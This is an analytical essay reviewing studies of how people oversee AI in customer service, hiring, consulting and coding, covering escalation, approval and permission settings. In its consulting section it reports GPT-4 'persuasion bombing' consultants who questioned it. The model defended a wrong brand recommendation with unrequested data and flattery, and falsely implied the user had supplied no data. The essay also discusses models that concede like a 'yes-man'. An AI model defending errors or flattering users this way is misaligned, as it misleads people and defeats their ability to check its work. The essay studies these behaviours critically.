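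The best workers' quality fell in both studies, but the explanations differ. Ni and colleagues doubt that Taobao's best workers relied too much on the tool, since they used it less than others and were more sceptical of it. They point instead to workers handling several chats at once, 2.7 on average. When top performers used the tool, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages, and more customers came straight back. On this account, the suggestion speeds up the opening but disrupts the worker's rhythm afterwards. The comparison is limited because "best" here means the best-rated people in their first year. Taobao also considers past performance when matching customers with workers, so the top group may have received different cases.

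### When the AI answers first

The Taobao workers also chatted only with customers whom a chatbot had failed to satisfy. The chatbot looked up customers' orders and offered solutions from a fixed list, and customers could move on to a person if that failed. Before the experiment, customers gave one or two points out of five to 35% of the chats they rated, a figure that excludes problems the chatbot had already settled.

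When an AI takes over the simple requests, staff are left with the hard ones. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a day, of which 800 are simple and take a worker five minutes each, while 200 are hard and take twenty. Workers resolve 95% of the simple requests and 60% of the hard ones. If an AI handles all the simple requests, 80% of customers never reach a person, but the staff's working time falls only by half, because the hard requests already took up the other half. The average request they handle now takes twenty minutes instead of eight, and their resolution rate drops from 88% to 60%, although they are as good at the work as before. A company that compares them with last year's figures will think they have got worse, and one that sets staffing by the number of requests will give them too little time.

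How far this happens depends on whether the AI removes the easy cases, which are not always the common ones. At the software company, payroll and account access made up half of all chats, and the percentages that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report imply that these chats took at least as long as those on rare topics. Human agents there would have been left with slower chats on average if an AI had taken over the straightforward questions within every topic, but not if it had taken over payroll questions.

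Companies that let AI answer first report that it handles a very large share of requests without a person. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study based on interviews with executives and project leaders, quotes the head of AI at a food delivery company, who says an agent fully handles 90% to 95% of complaints about missing or wrong orders. A technology company in the same study reached 82% "ticket deflection", meaning that 82% of support requests never reached a person. Deflection is an output measure that counts a customer who gave up as a success, the same as one who got her refund. Taobao's three-day measure of repeat contacts would distinguish some of these cases, but it would miss customers who gave up for good, since they don't make contact again either.

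Still, customer service suits escalation better than most work does, because customers notice many of the failures themselves. Someone whose dinner did not arrive knows it even if the AI concludes otherwise, and can complain again or ask for a human. The theory of passing up exceptions assumes that the AI recognises what it cannot solve, but on Taobao the customer could do part of the recognising. This protection is weaker when the customer can't judge the answer, such as when an AI wrongly denies that she is entitled to a refund, and it disappears if the company makes a person hard to reach.

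The change is also harder to carry out than the best figures suggest. The technology company redesigned its support around AI and launched in six months, but a major bank told Pereira and colleagues that its projects of this kind take several years. Across all kinds of work, 61% of the successful projects they studied had followed at least one failure. For example, a translation company failed in its first attempt to use AI for recruiting. It had not accounted for bias in its screening algorithms, and it had expected AI to fix a broken process. The company mapped out the process before its second attempt, which used automated video interviews for the first round and took about a month to build.

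### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Recruiting lacks the safeguard that customers provide. If a company wrongly rejects an applicant, she can't prove it, and the company never learns how well she would have done the job. So it matters even more who collects the information about her and who makes the decision.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested the use of AI to interview job applicants while recruiters made the hiring decisions. The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies, and covered entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications and randomised the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. Recruiters interviewed the first group. An AI voice agent interviewed the second by phone, after telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human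 would make the decision. The third group could choose either interviewer. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 61% predicted that interviews would be worse with the AI, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people hired would stay. The results for the two groups without a choice were as follows.

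| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. These gains came even though 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because the system failed.

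More applicants started work after an AI interview, but those who started were no more likely to stay for a month. In the 2025 paper, 626 of the 763 people who started after a human interview stayed that long, as did 2,172 of the 2,653 who started after an AI interview, which is 82% in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, describes people who started the job after an AI interview as 6% more likely to stay for a month, but the paper's comparison behind that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

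This is still a good result for the AI. If recruiters had simply become more lenient, the additional hires would probably have been worse and dropped out more often. The newest version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of hires. But none of these measures covers applicants who received no offer, so the experiment shows only that recruiters accepted more people without an apparent loss of quality. It can't show whether they identified a larger share of the good candidates.

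### Why the reviewers made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI collecting better information. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The AI's interviews also had more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews, such as longer exchanges.

Another possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that human recruiters cut more interviews short. They ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough, compared with about 7% for the AI. A recruiter who does this has in effect made the hiring decision alone, in the middle of a conversation, and leaves little to review. The AI usually continued the interview, so more applicants reached the stage where someone looked at a full record. This change in procedure may account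 for some of the additional offers, and a company could also require it of its human interviewers.

Separating interviewing from judging may also have affected the results. In the human group, the same recruiter did both, while in the AI group, the recruiter judged an interview she had not held. A fourth group, in which one recruiter interviewed and a different one decided, would have distinguished this effect from that of the AI interviewer. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had done and scored those somewhat higher, mainly by giving a middling score where they might otherwise have given a low one.

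The recruiters still seem to have treated the AI interviews with some caution. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points when the recruiter had held the interview herself, and by about 4 when the AI had. After adjusting for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, the increases were 10 and 7 points. Recruiters also gave the language test more weight after an AI interview. The test did not depend on the interview, so relying on it more was a sensible way to oversee a system one doesn't fully trust.

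It helped that the AI gave the reviewers a recorded conversation and left the judgement to them. With no recommendation to approve, they could not defer to one out of automation bias. In checkpoint terms, this is an output review in which the reviewer has to make the judgement herself. But she loses the chance to ask a question that occurs to her only when she hears the recording.

Applicants could book AI interviews sooner, but recruiters took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI as moving the queue from scheduling and interviewing to evaluation, so some of the extra time may have been spent waiting rather than reviewing.

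### What applicants chose

Of the applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who came in person. Convenience probably explains much of this preference, because the AI could hold the interview at any time, including immediately. Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on both tests than those who chose a recruiter. If employers noticed this pattern, choosing the AI could itself count against an applicant.

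In a survey after the interview, applicants interviewed by the AI and those interviewed by a recruiter were almost equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to than a recruiter. Only 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the recruiter group. But the 6.0% represents about 20 people, and only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey.

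*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruiting, points out that all of this evidence comes from one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The 2025 paper discloses that he accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

Recruiters elsewhere see more of the AI's own judgement. In the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interviewed applicants and wrote a report summarising their skills. Recruiters who saw these reports shortlisted people with weaker résumés and stronger AI-assessed skills than recruiters who did not. The reports clearly influenced recruiters' decisions, but whether the people they shortlisted were better candidates depends on how good the assessments were. In one experiment, all 4,323 applicants were invited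 to the AI interview but only 1,108 completed it, so the reports covered only the most willing quarter of applicants.

A bias in such a system can be hard for any single recruiter to see. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies in a partly automated public employment service. The overall figures showed equal treatment of groups, but breakdowns by salary, age and combinations of characteristics showed disparities. A caseworker who checks one candidate at a time could not notice these disparities, because finding them required looking at the whole record.

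### Fifty-one successful deployments

For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira and colleagues collected 51 cases across many kinds of work from 41 organisations between August 2025 and February 2026, and sorted them by how much people were involved. Under "escalation", the AI handles at least 80% of the work alone, and people review exceptions or a sample of no more than a fifth. Under "approval", the AI does the work and a person approves every output before it takes effect. Under "collaboration", which is closest to the chat pattern, the person and the AI work together throughout each task.

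The median productivity gain was 71% under escalation and 30% under approval. The study also gives a typical arrangement and an average gain for each of six business functions.

| Function | Typical arrangement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Escalation | 90% |
| Field service | Approval | 80% |
| Customer support | Escalation | 71% |
| Clinical documentation | Approval | 66% |
| Coding | Collaboration | 54% |
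| Claims processing | Escalation | 50% |

The type of work seems to matter at least as much as the type of oversight. In the table, field service, where people typically approve the output, gained more than customer support and claims processing, where they typically don't. Both approval functions in the table are also far above the approval median of 30%, so other approval cases must have gained much less, though averages and medians are not directly comparable. It is therefore doubtful that a company could more than double its gain just by having people approve less, even though the two medians differ by that much.

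Pereira and colleagues acknowledge the main reason, which is that companies use escalation for high-volume tasks where they can correct mistakes, and approval or collaboration for regulated or high-stakes work. A food delivery company that refunds an order twice loses a few dollars, while doctors have to approve AI-drafted notes because the notes are legal documents. The data give no reason to think that the two would swap gains if they swapped arrangements.

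A second problem is that the study includes only deployments that worked. Suppose ten companies try escalation, and three gain 70% each while the other seven give up with no gain. Ten more try approval, and eight gain 30% each while the other two gain nothing. A study of only the successes would show a gain of 70% for escalation and 30% for approval, but the average across all the companies that tried each would be 21% for escalation and 24% for approval. These numbers are invented, and the true failure rates could just as well favour escalation, so a sample of successes cannot show which approach has the higher average gain.

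The companies also mostly reported the gains themselves, through people who had led or sponsored the projects. Pereira and colleagues asked for internal documents where they could, but firms do not all define productivity the same way. One counts tickets that never reach a person, while another counts hours per task.

A better experiment could randomly assign staff doing the same task either to approve every result or to see only the exceptions. Jabarian and Henkel's study is the closest to this, but a recruiter made every decision in every group. It therefore tests who should hold the conversation, but not how many of the results a person needs to see.

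A productivity gain doesn't measure errors. One of the 51 cases is a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year. After an AI began reading them and entering the data into the financial system, the staff for this work fell from seven people to two. The reported accuracy is 85%. If that figure applies to whole invoices, about 15,000 a year contain a mistake. The company's president had told the project team that 80% was "perfect for us", because he wanted to clear the backlog and move people to other work. He may well be right about his own business, where a wrong invoice costs little and an underpaid vendor will call. But the productivity gain would be the same whether the two remaining employees caught most of the mistakes or hardly any.

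## Consultants in chat: faster work and the difficulty of checking by conversation

Support workers who sent a suggested reply soon saw how the customer reacted, but years may pass before a consultant's client learns whether a recommendation was right. The consultant therefore has to judge the model's answer herself. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, tested how well people do this in a chat.

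### Two tasks for 758 consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2023 experiment with 758 early-career BCG consultants. The AI was GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time, in a chat window that worked much like ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly gave each consultant one of two tasks. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI as a baseline, and was then randomly assigned to do the task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts. BCG commended the best 20% of performers to their supervisors, while the worst 5% lost a recognition that counts towards the annual bonus.

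In the first task, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. They answered 18 questions, which ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 could give good answers to simple prompts on this task.

The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to interpret the figures. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

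| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: clarity and persuasiveness out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, the groups with GPT-4 answered about 12% more questions, worked about 25% faster and earned grades about 32% higher. (Older summaries put the gain in quality at 40%.) Consultants who had done worse on the baseline exercise gained most, but the better half also improved considerably, unlike the most skilled support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, who gained nothing significant from suggested replies.

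### Losing a right answer

On the brand task, GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. Across the two AI groups, 65% chose the right brand, compared with 84% of the group without AI. This implies that at least 19 of every 84 consultants who would have been right on their own, or nearly a quarter, got it wrong with GPT-4. They were working in their own field, had the interview notes, and were free to ignore what GPT-4 wrote.

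They also stopped about seven minutes sooner without the training and eleven minutes sooner with it. BCG does not consider hours when it evaluates work delivered on time, so they had little to gain by hurrying and could have spent those minutes rereading the interviews.

The training did not help. Consultants who had watched the videos and read the guides were right less often than those who had only the chat window, although the 11-point difference could be chance. The same training had slightly raised grades on the shoe task, so learning to get better text out of a model evidently doesn't teach people to notice when its conclusion is wrong.

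The 19 points come from a single case that the researchers designed to be too hard for one model, so they do not measure how much AI harms consulting in general. That model is now several generations old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to bring more tasks within AI's abilities. They call the boundary of those abilities a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it.

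The more lasting result is that consultants who were able to find the right answer, and had good reason to, accepted a wrong one that read well. Better models make this matter less often, but they also make it harder to avoid. If a model got 95% of such cases right, a consultant who copied every answer would beat the 84% that her colleagues achieved unaided, so she would have little reason to stay in practice for the remaining 5%.

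### Creating content and making decisions

The two tasks fit a broader pattern. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that AI helps more with creating content than with making decisions. They add that both can occur within the same project, so a consultant may move from the first to the second without noticing that she should now be more careful.

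One likely reason is that a person creating something can easily discard bad suggestions. If she needs one good idea for a shoe and gets ten, the nine poor ones do no harm. When she is making a decision, the model gives her one answer, and if it is wrong she must reject it just to do as well as she would have alone.

Some of the contrast may also come from how the researchers measured success. Of the two tasks, only the brand memos had a right answer. Separate graders, who did not know the right brand, scored the memos for clarity and persuasiveness, and the memos written with GPT-4 scored 18% to 25% higher. If the researchers had used only these grades, AI would have appeared to help with both tasks.

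The shoe grades may also reward polish, so the researchers tested for this in several ways. Adjusting for spelling and grammar errors made almost no difference, and when people with experience in footwear design regraded all 18 answers, the gains were slightly larger. But when such experts rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, ignoring spelling and grammar, the gain was 12% to 14%. GPT-4 seems to have improved the ideas themselves, though by less than it improved the full answers.

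### Three ways of using the same chat

The consultants worked in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the BCG experiment, examined the recorded conversations of the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand task. According to MIT Sloan, the consultants could use GPT-4 as they wished. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes the three styles that emerged.

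"Centaurs" chose which parts of the task to do themselves and which to give to GPT-4. One of the BCG researchers, quoted in a post by Ma, gives the example of choosing the statistical methods himself and letting the AI draw the graphs. "Cyborgs" worked back and forth with the model throughout, for instance by starting a sentence for it to finish, giving it a role to play or challenging what it wrote. "Self-automators" handed over more or less the whole task.

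AllMind's summary of the article gives the following shares and results.

| Style | Share of consultants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Among the most persuasive memos |
| Centaur | 14% | Most accurate; also among the most persuasive |
| Self-automator | 27% | Fastest; polished memos |

The self-automators matter most for comparing the two positions. They saw every answer in the chat, but they worked like someone who delegates a task to an agent and looks over the result, and they may not have looked closely. More than a quarter of the consultants worked this way, although the task was part of their profession and their bonus depended on it. A firm therefore can't assume that its staff will direct the work just because it gives them a chat tool instead of an agent.

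The researchers did not assign the styles, and only about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%) worked like centaurs, so the results don't establish that everyone should. A consultant who spotted the crucial detail in the interviews early had less need to ask GPT-4 for a recommendation, and might have used it only to tidy her memo. Her accuracy would then explain her style rather than result from it. To test whether the style itself improves accuracy, researchers would have to assign styles at random.

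The researchers also linked the styles to learning. In their account, centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs became better at using AI, and self-automators gained neither. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use makes this plausible. But although a task of about half an hour can show who practised a skill, it is far too short to show whether anyone's skills faded.

### What happened when consultants objected

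Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output on the brand task by asking for justification, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that GPT-4's replies kept the original recommendation and gave more forceful arguments for it, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

In a hypothetical exchange, a consultant pastes the spreadsheet and interview notes into the chat, and the AI recommends Brand A, whose sales grew fastest. She remembers that a store manager in the notes attributed much of this growth to a clearance sale, so she asks whether the recommendation takes the interviews into account. The AI replies with a table of growth rates, market figures and a comparison with competitors that she hadn't asked for, all in favour of Brand A. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating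 LLM Output?* describes giving users large amounts of unrequested data as one of the tactics that could lead them to override their own expert judgement.

She then quotes the store manager. The next reply is warmer. It apologises for the oversight, compliments her on her careful reading and promises a transparent reassessment, which still ranks Brand A first. When she objects that Brand B grew faster once the sale is left out, the third reply treats the sale as a minor correction, sets out a neat calculation, refers to what "we" have established and still recommends Brand A.

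The consultant has now read several pages supporting Brand A but has learned nothing new about the sale. The apology and the compliment make it look as if the model has considered her objection. In the real conversations, GPT-4 wrote, for example, "You are correct in your assessment". In another reply, it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the user had not supplied any financial data.

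Downes points out that the study used a model from 2023, which limits what it can show about current models. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and writes that if he were a business student, he too might defend his approach against a professor's judgement. This objection is less convincing, since 84% of the consultants without AI independently chose the same brand. They would probably have been more evenly divided if the case had no right answer.

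It is also unclear how often the full escalation occurred. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, an article on a training site, counts 132 attempts at validation and reports that the pattern held in all of them. That would be fewer than two attempts per person, so few consultants could have gone through all three stages unless one attempt covers several messages. Walsh also does not report how many consultants gave in. The study documents what GPT-4 wrote in reply to objections rather than how far those replies changed anyone's mind.

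One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but the evidence supports a narrower claim about people who checked an answer by asking the system that had produced it. Someone who checked the interview notes instead would not have seen these replies.

### Asking the author or checking a source

When a colleague defends a recommendation, her defence tells the listener something, because most people find it harder to defend a mistake once someone has pointed it out. A model's defence is informative only if it is more likely to come when the answer is right. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

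$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{defence})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{defence})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{defence} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{defence} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The left side is the odds that the answer is correct once the consultant has heard the model defend it. It equals the odds before the defence, multiplied by the rate at which the model defends correct answers divided by the rate at which it defends wrong ones.

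Suppose a consultant is 70% confident in a model's recommendation. If the model defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, hearing it defend the recommendation should raise her confidence only to 71%. She could check the interview notes instead. If they support 95% of right recommendations but only 20% of wrong ones, finding support should raise her confidence to 92%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 13%. These percentages are made up, but they show why an hour of questioning the model can be less informative than two minutes with the notes.

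A model that concedes too readily is just as hard to check by conversation. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) describes the common complaint that language models behave like a "yes-man" and go along with the assumptions in a prompt. If a model gives way to the consultant's objections on 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, its agreement should lower her confidence in an answer only from 70% to 69%. A company that trained its model to concede more readily would get rid of persuasion bombing, but the conversation would be a better check only if the model's reaction depended on whether she was right.

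The reply makes a poor check because a language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier recommendation and whatever the user has written. If it misread the spreadsheet the first time, it is now working partly from that misreading. Ferrazzi and Smith argue in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* that review inside the same chat is no longer independent.

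A source outside the conversation, such as the notes that record the store manager's remark, stays the same however she phrases her question. So does a legal database, and checking one would have shown that six cases lawyers in New York once submitted to a court were fictitious. But many judgements can't be checked against such a source. She can use the notes to check whether there was a clearance sale, but not whether a brand will still be fashionable in five years. For a forecast like that, the best she can do may be to check the facts it rests on and judge the rest herself.

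Questions to the model can still be useful if they lead to something she can check. When she asks which interview supports a claim, the model points her to a passage, which helps only once she looks for it in the notes. If the passage isn't there, she has still learned something. Asking whether the model is sure only gives her more text to evaluate.

Walsh reports two further suggestions from the researchers. Users can ask for neutral, academic replies, which may make the text less persuasive but won't correct the misreading behind it. Companies can also run "judge agents", separate language models that criticise the first one's output. A judge that receives only the finished memo can check whether its argument is coherent, but the wrong memos in the brand task often read well. A judge with the original spreadsheet and interviews could find the clearance sale, but if it is the same model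 or a similar one, it may overlook the remark for the same reason the first model did.

### What the person in the chat still has

Someone who prefers the chat pattern can reply that 65% of these consultants still recommended the correct brand, on a task designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They knew what the client had asked, they saw each answer as it came, and they could change direction before building a memo on a mistake. The sales manager had the same advantages when she noticed the cancelled orders. A consultant who finds the clearance sale after the first answer can start a new conversation with corrected figures before anything goes to the client.

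She gets each of these advantages only if she brings something into the conversation that the model has missed, and the self-automators brought in very little. The BCG experiment also had no group that only approved a finished memo from an agent, so it can't show whether the chat led to more correct answers than a checkpoint would have.

The people who graded the memos come closest to such a group. They were business students and BCG consultants from outside the experiment, and like a busy partner doing an output review, they read finished documents without knowing the right brand. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' estimates imply that memos recommending the wrong brand scored about 7 out of 10 for clarity and persuasiveness when written with GPT-4, while memos recommending the right brand averaged 6 when written without it. The comparison is rough, because only 20 people in the group without AI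 chose the wrong brand, and the graders' job was to assess the argument, not to find errors. Still, a partner choosing between two such memos on the strength of their arguments, without the interview notes that the consultant in the chat had, would probably have sent the client the wrong one.

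## Programmers: from directing each step to reviewing finished code

Unlike the BCG consultants, a programmer who doubts a model's answer can test it by running it. A crash or failed test reveals a problem however well the model has described its work, so code should be among the easier things to hand over and check afterwards. Programmers also took up agents earlier than most professions, so researchers can compare directing with reviewing within one profession.

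A coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot completes lines as the programmer types, and it answers questions in a side panel of the code editor. The programmer puts the code in place, runs it and deals with the errors. A coding agent takes a description of the task, finds the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and responds to errors by itself. In a company, the result usually becomes a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the shared program. A colleague reads it, comments, and approves or rejects it. Programmers reviewed code this way long before AI, so there are records of the practice from before agents arrived.

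### The same people with both tools

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding assistant, Copilot, with an open-source agent, OpenHands, in the spring of 2025. The participants were 20 students who used Copilot every week and had never used an agent. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each student worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Both tasks were of the same type, such as fixing a bug in an existing software library or collecting data from the web and analysing it. The researchers picked tasks that existing agents had not solved, so pasting in the instructions was unlikely to be enough.

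| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| Minutes of the person's time per correct solution | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| Minutes including the agent's working time | 25.1 | 27.9 |

With 20 participants, those rates correspond to five correct solutions with Copilot and twelve with the agent. Nobody using Copilot solved either web-data task in the time available.

Whether the agent halved the person's time depends on how that time is counted. Chen and colleagues counted everything from start to finish for Copilot, but for the agent they counted only the gaps between the agent stopping and its first action after the next message. They didn't count time spent watching the agent work or reading files as it changed them. Measured from start to finish, the agent was slightly slower, and one participant wrote of "just kind of sitting there". The programmer saves time only if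 she does something else while the agent works, and then she isn't watching it.

Much of the saving came from setup chores. With Copilot, participants had to install the right version of Python and the packages each project needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. The agent did this without instructions. Programmers lose little oversight by handing this work over, because a program won't start if its packages are missing.

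When debugging, participants with Copilot always ran the code themselves, while those with the agent tended to ask it to run the code and explain what it had changed. This is better than asking GPT-4 to defend a brand recommendation, because the output of a test comes from the program. But the agent still chooses what to run and describes the result. One participant had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so why. Another hadn't expected it to create ten new files of more than a thousand lines each.

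Some 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than that of the agent, OpenHands. The sample was small, so this could be chance (p = 0.07), but their explanations make sense. One said that Copilot's bad code and errors made the changes understandable. Participants generally rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer, but they leaned towards staying with Copilot.

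OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is several generations old, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to what people achieve with agents now. The difference in understanding may well last longer, because a better agent makes fewer of the errors that forced Copilot's users to read the code, and it can produce more code between messages.

### Measuring speed when nobody wants to work without AI

The best-known study of programmers' speed found the opposite, though its result is now dated. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task in their own projects, whether they could use AI. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that tasks took 19% longer with it. The developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

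According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the developers used a limited agent interactively and did not let it work alone. They accepted less than 44% of what it generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. METR therefore measured something close to the chat pattern, with early tools, among people who knew their own code extremely well. The slowdown is weak evidence about handing a task to a current agent. The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss, because so much of the evidence on AI at work comes from people estimating their own gains. For example, the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic (2025) surveyed among its staff reported an average productivity boost of 50%.

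When METR tried again, developers had become reluctant to do tasks without AI, and METR (2026) concluded that this selection had made its data unreliable. If developers hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand, the experiment loses those on which AI saves the most time, and the measured gain is too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% across the sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay to get developers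 to accept the condition without AI.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago avoided this difficulty by studying a product change that was not made for research. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, made its agent the default way of generating code. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not, before and after the switch. Weekly merges rose by 39%, according to the newsletter summary *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, and the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not change significantly over the following six months. Schulz, writing for Cursor, gives the same figure for merges.

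Because the event was a change of default inside an AI tool, this result is closer to the effect of moving from assistant to agent than to the effect of having AI at all. However, eight organisations is a small comparison group, and merged code has been accepted but wasn't necessarily needed.

Experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often than beginners did. They may write clearer instructions and so get better code, or they may read the code less closely. The acceptance rate alone can't show which, but the developers' messages give some support to the first explanation. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that almost two in three opening messages asked the agent to implement something, while more experienced coders were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation of existing code. Asking for a plan resembles plan approval, except that the programmer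 initiates it.

### Who decides what in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest attempt to measure how much of the thinking programmers hand over to AI, which speed doesn't show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

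On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

The count gives every decision the same weight, so it can make this division of labour look more sensible than it is. In the sales report, "leave out cancelled orders" would have been a planning decision if the manager had thought to say it. She didn't, so the agent decided how to treat cancelled orders in one line of a database query, and that execution decision changed the report's main figure. A programmer who keeps 70% of the planning can lose control of an important decision in the same way, because the agent settles whatever her plan leaves out.

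A typical session has about four turns, each starting with a prompt from the person. Claude responds to each prompt with an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all the output from four such turns, nearly 10,000 words, would take about forty minutes at ordinary reading speed. Claude took about eight actions per turn when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

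Claude also rated how expert each person seemed at the task. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert on a script if they know exactly which rules it must enforce.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

"Verified success" means that the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the session succeeded. Across all sessions, novices reached it 15% of the time and people rated intermediate or higher reached it 28% to 33% of the time. Most of the gain came from moving beyond novice. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations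 reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

The people who know most about a task let the agent do the most between prompts, which fits the idea that expertise makes delegation safer. But much of the raw difference in actions seems to come from other factors. In the raw figures, experts' prompts led to 140% more actions than novices' prompts. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41%.

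Some of the link between expertise and success would appear even if knowledge made no difference to the quality of the code, because the two measures overlap. Claude judged expertise partly by what the person asked it to verify, and verified success requires verifiable evidence. A programmer who tells the agent to run the tests therefore looks more expert and is also more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript. Claude also looked at who corrected whom, which could depend on how well the session was going. Knowledge probably does make a difference, since the looser measure of at least partial success also rises, from 77% for novices to 91% or 92% from intermediate upwards. It is hard to say how much difference it makes, and nobody in the study checked whether the code worked after the session ended.

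### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

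Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes their higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". It also argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since what matters is whether they are in a position to intervene.

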